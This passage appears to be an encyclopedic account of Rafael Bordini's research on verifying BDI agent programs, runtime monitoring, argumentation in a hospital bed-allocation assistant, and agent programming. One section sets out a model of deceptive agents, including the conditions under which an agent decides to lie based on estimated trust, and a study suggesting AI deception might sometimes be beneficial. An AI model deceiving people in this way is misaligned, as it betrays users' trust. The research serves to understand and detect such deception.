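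The savings depend on the program. In one small example from the same paper, every plan could affect the property, so slicing removed nothing. The paper also only sketches its proof of correctness. *Property-based slicing for agent verification*, by Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2009), gives a fuller account. It shows that the sliced program goes through the same relevant states in the same order as the original, though it may stay in them for fewer steps. No property can detect this difference, because the property language cannot express "in the very next state".

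*Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification* (Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that Bordini's 2009 method cut the running time for one property by 61%. It also presents an improved algorithm that uses the order of steps in a plan and the goals an agent starts with, both of which Bordini's algorithm ignored. The new algorithm can remove parts of plans, whereas his could remove only whole plans.

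### One framework for several languages

CASP worked only for AgentSpeak, and writing a separate translation for every other agent language would have been slow and error-prone. Researchers at Durham and Liverpool therefore built a shared framework, which they first presented in *A Flexible Framework for Verifying Agent Programs* (Dennis, Farwer and colleagues, 2008). *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011), which Bordini wrote with Dennis, Fisher and one other colleague, describes the framework in full.

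The framework has two parts. The Agent Infrastructure Layer is a set of Java classes for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions that developers can use to build an interpreter for a BDI language. Agent JPF is an extended version of JPF that checks properties of agents running in such an interpreter. An interpreter for the language SAAPL took about a week to write and debug, and one for GOAL took about two. The team also verified a system that combined agents written in SAAPL, GOAL and a third language, Gwendolen. The AgentSpeak interpreter was still unfinished in 2011.

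One test program was an auction in which the highest bidder would normally win with 200. Two other agents, with bids of 100 and 150, could pool their money and win with 250, and the team checked that this strategy worked. The tests involved only a handful of agents because the number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents.

The framework was also slow. Dennis and colleagues rewrote the garbage robots in Gwendolen and checked the same property about continuing the search. The check covered 23,655 states and took nine hours, or more than a second per state. This was half the time JPF had needed before, but JPF had changed in the meantime, so the comparison is weak evidence about the framework. They attributed the slowness largely to JPF rather than to support for several languages. Still, Spin had checked this property in about a minute, so the older translation was far more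 practical for anyone who only needed AgentSpeak.

A proof from the framework applies only to the interpreter used, and the team did not prove that their GOAL interpreter matched GOAL's formal definition. To save time, Agent JPF also generally checks a property only at the end of a reasoning cycle, so it can miss a violation that appears and disappears within the cycle.

### Checking messages while the agents run

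Runtime verification avoids the growth in states by checking only what a system does while it runs. Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022), in *RV4JaCa*, apply this to messages between agents in JaCaMo. Bordini was one of the six authors. Each message goes through the following steps:

1. A Java program called a sniffer observes the message.
2. An artifact in the shared environment converts the message to a standard data format and sends it to a monitor.
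3. The monitor compares the message with rules written in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which describes permitted sequences of events.
4. If the message breaks a rule, the artifact can inform a special agent, which warns the agents involved.

The example is a dialogue system that helps hospital staff allocate beds. Staff can ask the assistant agent to validate a bed allocation plan. If the assistant returns a result that needs a decision, the user must respond, for example by accepting or declining the allocation, before changing the subject. Model checking could not establish in advance that users will do this, because they can type whatever they like. A monitor can detect when they don't, without the programmer having to add the check to every agent.

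Another rule requires an agent to answer a question before anyone sends another message. In the bed system, the assistant must consult another agent before it answers the user, and the rule, read literally, would forbid this. The rule would have to apply only to selected messages or allow one exchange inside another.

RV4JaCa checks only the current run, so it cannot show that a violation will never happen. It does not recover from violations itself, so developers have to write the recovery for each application. The monitor checks messages but not the beliefs or intentions behind them, which Engelmann and colleagues leave to future work. They demonstrate the system on two rules but do not measure how much it slows the agents down or how many errors it catches. The same six authors published a journal version in 2023, which dblp lists under a title that adds robotic applications.

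### Decisions and the physical world

The main objection to proofs about agent programs is that they cover the decisions the programmer coded, but much can go wrong elsewhere. A robot's arm may slip more often than the model allows, or a learned image classifier may mistake a person for a shadow. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that a program meant for a real robot must be checked against an abstraction of its environment. The code that moves the arm is also outside the agent's plans.

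After their work with Bordini, Dennis and Fisher developed a way, with other colleagues, to verify an agent's decisions separately from its physical behaviour. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues argue in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) that the traditional method of modelling the two together scales poorly as the decisions become more complex.

This still leaves the question of what to assume about the world. Winikoff and colleagues let any relevant observation appear or disappear at any time. In their cruise-control example, accelerating does not automatically bring the car to the speed limit, and the sensors may report at some later point that it has got there. One property in the paper is that the car accelerates only when it believes this is safe:

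□((Does car accelerate) ⇒ (Bel car safe))

A proof of this property would cover every sequence of sensor reports in the model, including false ones. It would show that the agent never knowingly accelerates into danger, which helps investigators determine whether an accident came from a bad decision or bad information. But if a faulty classifier reports that the road is clear, the car can satisfy the property and still hit someone. Allowing any observation also makes it hard to prove that an agent will eventually succeed. The small garbage robot would fail its check, because the model would include a run in which the garbage never disappears. Proofs of success need assumptions about the world that engineers have to test separately.

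The reply is therefore a convincing defence of checking decisions, but checking them does not make the whole system safe. Winikoff and colleagues report that researchers have used the framework in this limited role for autonomous aircraft, spacecraft and road vehicles.

Dennis, Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matthew Webster extended it to ethics in their 2016 article "Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems". Their agent ranks its available plans by an ethical policy people have given it, and they verify that the agent chooses the most ethical plan given its beliefs. The proof does not show that the policy is right. Bordini was not an author, and dblp's April 2025 list of his publications has no title on verifying ethical choices.

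The 2023 article on RV4JaCa is the latest work on verification in that list. In 2026, Bordini returned to the design of agent languages in a paper with Hübner and others on goal-based plans.

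## Research at PUCRS, community roles and public positions

At PUCRS, Bordini coordinates the SMART (Semantic, Multi-Agent, and Robotic Technologies) research group. The group's website, Grupo Smart, gives its aim as technology "for the social good and sustainability". Its members work on argumentation, planning, verification and agent languages, and hope to apply this work to areas such as assisted living, disaster management and patrols of protected land. Some of Bordini's publications on dblp fit this aim closely, including a 2019 paper on GoDonnie, a robot programming language meant to improve the orientation and mobility skills of visually impaired people, and two 2020 papers that present a disaster-response simulation.

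Two of his lines of research at PUCRS, argumentation and deception, concern what agents tell each other and when the listener should believe it.

### How an agent builds an argument

Bordini has worked mainly with Alison Panisson, and later also with Peter McBurney of King's College London, on reasoning with defeasible rules, whose conclusions stand until someone gives a good enough reason against them. For example, a hospital may keep adults and adolescents in separate rooms but let them share one on a crowded night, and programmers can write this policy as a defeasible rule. The three published "A computational model of argumentation schemes for multi-agent systems" in 2021.

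An argumentation scheme is a template for a common pattern of reasoning, with critical questions that test whether the pattern works in a particular case. The philosopher Douglas Walton described many of these schemes. In one, someone in a position to know about a subject says that something is true, so it is plausibly true. The critical questions are whether the person really is in a position to know, is honest, and actually said it.

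If a ward nurse tells an agent that a bed is free, the agent fills in the template with the nurse's name and the claim, and concludes that the bed is free. If it then learns that the nurse has been off duty since yesterday, the answer to the first critical question undermines the conclusion, and the agent should withdraw it. Jason's source labels let the agent trace the claim back to the nurse. Panisson, Bordini and their colleagues also used these labels to let agents choose between conflicting arguments based on how much they trust the sources.

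The same method can produce explanations. Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2023), in *MAIDS*, describe a framework for dialogue systems, with Bordini as one of the authors. One of its rules for hospital beds looks like this in simplified form:

```
unsuitable(B,P)  if  patient(P), hospital_bed(B),
                     needs_care(P,C1), has_care(B,C2),
                     different(C1,C2)
```

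The agent has stored the facts that Patient8 needs intensive care and that bed 202b offers minimal care. It applies the rule to these facts and concludes that the bed is unsuitable. When somebody challenges the conclusion, the agent replies with the rule and the facts it used. Another agent then uses a template to tell the user that the bed is unsuitable because the patient needs intensive care, the bed is for minimal care, and the two are different. This explanation lists the steps the program actually took, so a user who disagrees can see which fact or rule to dispute.

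### A disagreement about bed 202b

In MAIDS, agents follow a protocol with five main moves: assert, accept, question, challenge and justify. An agent asserts a claim only if it has an acceptable argument for it, and accepts another agent's claim only if it has no acceptable argument against it. The system records each agent's commitments. Asserting a claim adds it to that record, and justifying it adds the supporting rules and facts.

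The example dialogue is between a bed operator, a nurse and a software assistant. The operator wants to put Patient8 in a bed that another patient left the day before, which turns out to be 202b. The assistant says the bed is unsuitable, and the operator asks why. The reason depends on the hospital's ontology of beds and patients, so the participants leave the main conversation to discuss the ontology in a subdialogue.

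During the subdialogue, the operator questions a bed's classification as adolescent. The nurse then offers an exception that lets the patients share a room if they have the same gender and need the same type of care. This in effect raises a critical question about whether the age rule applies. The assistant checks the exception and finds that 202b still fails because the patients need different types of care. Everyone agrees and the main dialogue resumes. If they had disagreed, it would have resumed anyway, with the point unsettled.

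The nurse had also asked for the smallest room with the fewest patients, but the program that searches for good allocations found no bed that met this condition. The assistant asked for and got permission to use the nurse's exception instead, then suggested bed 201a, which the operator booked. The people in this dialogue can therefore change the rules for a single case without a programmer.

MAIDS also allows subdialogues about what someone believes or wants. If two agents disagree about a third agent's intentions, they can argue about that separately before returning to the main subject. The published example covers only the subdialogue about the ontology.

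### The assistant in the hospital

The assistant at first checked bed allocation plans. In *A Conversational Agent to Support Hospital Bed Allocation*, Engelmann, Cezar and colleagues (2021) started from an interview with a bed manager at Hospital Conceição, a public hospital in Porto Alegre with 784 beds. The hospital's software showed which patients needed beds and which beds were free, but the allocation rules were in a separate document. Staff had to look them up or remember them, and mistakes often happened because somebody overlooked a rule.

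In the 2021 system, a person proposes an allocation and the program checks it against the hospital's rules, written in a standard planning language. The first version used an existing checker that stopped at the first broken rule. The researchers replaced it with their own, which finds every broken rule. They also added an optimiser that places as many patients as possible while trying to keep critical patients close to the nurses' office.

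Dial4JaCa, an interface that Bordini's group published in 2021, connects the chatbot to the agents. Gatti and Mascardi (2022) describe how it works in *Towards VEsNA, a Framework for Managing Virtual Environments via Natural Language Agents*. Google's Dialogflow first classifies the user's sentence by its intent, such as asking for a bed check, and picks out details such as names. It sends these to Dial4JaCa, which passes them to an agent as new beliefs. These trigger one of the agent's plans, and the answer goes back through Dialogflow to the user. Gatti and Mascardi reused the interface to let users place objects in a virtual factory by typing instructions.

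Five professionals tried early versions of the bed checker: two bed managers at each of two hospitals and a doctor who advises on bed allocation. They found it useful, and the bed managers did not want a system that allocated beds by itself. The new version does not address all of their suggestions, contrary to the paper's abstract. One was that the program should interpret the free text in patients' records, and the paper's conclusion leaves work on those notes for later.

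Two staff members at PUCRS's university hospital, a bed manager and a medical coordinator, then tested the assistant built with MAIDS on invented patients. Both found its explanations easy to understand. But the program lacked some of the hospital's rules, including ones about infections and health insurance, so its explanations sometimes differed from the reasons the staff would have given. An explanation can therefore be clear and describe the program accurately even when the decision is wrong for the hospital. In such cases, the explanation is useful mainly because it lets staff spot the missing rule.

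The managers asked the researchers to help deploy the system once it could connect to the hospital's software. That request is better evidence that the system is useful than two questionnaires, although the managers made it before anyone had used the assistant with real patients. Débora Engelmann, the lead author of both papers, completed a doctorate on the subject in 2023. Bordini and Viviana Mascardi supervised her thesis, *Intentional Dialogues in Multi-Agent Systems Based on Ontologies and Argumentation*.

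The templates and hand-written rules limit what such an assistant can discuss, and Bordini's group has since tried to reduce the work of writing them. *A Knowledge Base of Argumentation Schemes for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), by Ferreira, Engelmann and colleagues, collects schemes for agent developers. That year Bordini also co-authored a paper on using large language models to translate arguments from ordinary language into a form agents can process.

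### Lies, bullshit and deception

Panisson, McBurney and Bordini have studied how agents can leave out premises that their listener already knows, as people usually do. This requires an agent to keep track of what the listener believes, an ability researchers call theory of mind. It can make communication shorter and clearer, but an agent that can predict what a listener will conclude can also mislead that listener.

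Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues (2018), in *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*, programmed an agent that could be dishonest in all three of these ways. McBurney, Simon Parsons and Bordini were the other authors. On the usual definitions, the three differ in what the speaker believes and what it wants the hearer to believe:

| | Speaker's belief about its own statement | What it wants from the hearer |
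|---|---|---|
| Lie | Believes it is false | Belief in the statement |
| Bullshit | Has no belief either way | Often just the impression that the speaker knows |
| Deception | May believe it is true or false | Belief in something the speaker thinks is false |

A deceiver can therefore tell the truth. A car dealer who knows that a car is safe but has a failing engine might mention only its safety, expecting the customer to conclude that the car is a good buy.

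The 2018 agent was certain about what its target believed. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, added uncertainty. They define deception as the intention to make another agent believe something that the deceiver believes is false, in order to achieve a further goal. Their deceiver is called Donald and his target is Ivan. If B stands for "believes" and D for "desires", Donald's state of mind is:

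B_Donald(¬φ) and D_Donald(B_Ivan(φ)) and B_Donald(B_Ivan(ψ ⇒ φ))

In the paper's example, ψ is "this BMW is safe" and φ is "I should buy it". Donald thinks both are false, wants Ivan to believe φ, and believes Ivan would infer φ from ψ. Ivan does not know whether the car is safe, so he asks.

Donald first imagines each possible answer and what Ivan would conclude from it. Only "it is safe" leads to a purchase. He then estimates his chance of success by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: Ivan's trust in him, his own skill at reading that trust, and his confidence in his picture of Ivan's mind. With all three at 0.8, the estimate is

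0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

A "reckless" Donald tries to deceive at 0.25 or above, so he says the car is safe. A "cautious" Donald needs 0.75 and would tell the truth. Ivan is "sceptical", meaning he believes an answer only if his trust is at least 0.75. His trust in Donald is 0.8, so he believes him and concludes that he should buy the car.

Sarkadi and colleagues consider their most significant result to be a different case, in which Ivan's trust is only 0.4 and Donald is cautious. The estimate falls to about 0.26, so Donald honestly says the car is unsafe. Ivan distrusts him, assumes the opposite is true, and decides to buy the car. The researchers call this "unintended deception" and conclude that scepticism can harm the sceptic.

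This result depends on Ivan treating an untrusted answer as evidence for its opposite, whereas a sensible customer would ignore it and ask a mechanic. If Ivan stayed undecided, the effect would disappear. The case also fails the paper's definition of deception, because Donald did not intend his answer to mislead. It still shows a real danger for agents that reverse everything a distrusted source tells them, since a dealer who knew about this habit could mislead them by telling the truth. Sarkadi and colleagues leave that strategy for later work because Donald would need a more detailed model of Ivan's reasoning.

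The formula for success is also questionable. It always gives a less skilled Donald a lower estimate, as if poor judgement made people underestimate how much others trust them, but it could just as easily make them overconfident. The researchers did not measure any of the three numbers, so the model shows how deception could work in an agent program but cannot predict how often it would succeed.

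They built a deceptive agent for a defensive reason. They expect that autonomous agents may one day have reasons to deceive, and argue that detecting this requires a model of how machines would do it. They also consider deception essential to any full theory of communication. The 2019 program only partly serves the defensive purpose, because Ivan cannot simulate Donald's reasoning to catch him, an ability they list as future work.

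Sarkadi later studied attitudes to deceptive AI in the workplace with Mei and Awad. Their paper, *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, suggests that deception by AI might be beneficial in some situations. Bordini is not an author of the paper, and the 2018 and 2019 work does not imply that he shares this view.

### "Agent programming in the cognitive era"

In 2020 Bordini, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, Koen Hindriks, Brian Logan and Alessandro Ricci published a position paper in the *Journal of Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (JAAMAS). They were responding to the claim that people would soon train intelligent systems instead of programming them. They argued that this claim overstated the likely effect of machine learning on agent development, and that BDI languages offered a good framework for combining learning with other techniques.

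They acknowledged weaknesses in these languages. The programmer has to supply most of the intelligence needed to use plans well, such as how to decide which plan best suits the situation or which intention is more urgent. Most platforms cannot create new plans.

The five authors proposed two ways to improve this. In "AI as a service", the AI technique stays outside the agent, which calls it when needed. For example, a Jason agent might send a recording to a speech recogniser and receive the words as beliefs. This is easy to add to existing platforms but does not change how the agent makes decisions. The other option is to embed AI in the reasoning cycle. An agent could learn from experience when a plan tends to work, use a planner to find a new one, or schedule its intentions so that they do not interfere with each other.

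An agent could have more freedom in pursuing some goals than others. A hospital might require an agent to follow a fixed procedure for giving medicine but let it learn how each patient prefers to receive reminders. As agents became more capable, developers would spend less time specifying every step and more time giving agents strategy, advice and social rules.

That description of the developer's job fits the agents of 2026 well. The best-known ones run on large language models and work out their own plans from instructions in ordinary language, while their developers supply goals, tools and limits. But this ability came from training general models, an approach the paper had played down. It also said that learning methods tend to be limited in scope, a judgement that language models have made out of date. In *Machine Learning for Cognitive BDI Agents*, Erduran still describes difficulty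 in learning new capabilities as a fundamental drawback of agents with hard-coded properties.

The paper's case for explicit intentions has held up better. A BDI agent stores the goal and plan behind each action, so a program can retrieve them and a model checker can reason about them. A language model can also write a plan, but nothing guarantees that the text matches the process that produced its action. The paper predicted that people would be reluctant to accept opaque decisions in medicine and disaster response, a concern that also applies to language models.

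Recent systems follow both of the paper's routes. ChatBDI keeps the language model outside the agent's reasoning, while NatBDI embeds it. Embedding the model makes the agent more flexible but weakens the advantage the authors valued most, because a proof about such an agent would have to allow for any output the model might produce, much as a proof about a robot has to allow for false sensor readings.

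### Workshops, conferences and boards

Bordini helped to build both the tools and the research community for agent programming. He was one of the organisers of ProMAS, a workshop series on programming multi-agent systems that began in Melbourne in 2003. He also co-organised seminars on the subject in 2006 and 2008 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. With Mehdi Dastani, Jürgen Dix and El Fallah Seghrouchni, he edited two books, published in 2005 and 2009, that compared the field's languages and platforms.

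Bordini co-edited the proceedings of the ninth ProMAS, held in Taipei in 2011, with Louise Dennis and Olivier Boissier. In 2013 ProMAS merged with two related workshops, on agent-oriented software engineering and on declarative agent languages, to form EMAS (Engineering Multi-Agent Systems). He co-edited the proceedings of EMAS 2019, held in Montreal, with Dennis and Yves Lespérance.

He also tried to connect the field with mainstream programming research. In 2011 and 2012 he co-organised AGERE!, a workshop on agents and actors, with Ricci and Gul Agha, a leading researcher on actor languages. In 2013 he, Rafael Cardoso and Hübner published benchmarks of communication in agent and actor languages.

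Bordini was programme co-chair of the AAMAS conference held in Istanbul in May 2015. His staff profile at PUCRS, written during his 2019–20 sabbatical, lists him on the editorial board of JAAMAS. It also lists him as an emeritus member of the boards of directors of IFAAMAS, the foundation behind AAMAS, and EURAMAS, the European association for the field, but does not give the start or end dates of his terms.

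### Public statements on AI

In his clearest public statements about the purpose of his work, Bordini describes its uses, such as disaster rescue and health care, which he mentioned in 2019. The PUCRS article that reported these remarks contains no comment from him on AI risk or regulation. He also planned to attend a June 2019 meeting in Trieste of a European research network on using intelligent systems to analyse digital evidence.

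Bordini has taken positions on some ethical questions in joint papers. In the 2021 hospital paper, he and his co-authors argue that people must make the final decision about beds, because a wrong decision can lead to deaths. In the 2019 deception paper, he and his co-authors warn that machines able to understand and deceive other minds would seriously threaten trust between people and AI. Neither paper proposes a law or policy.
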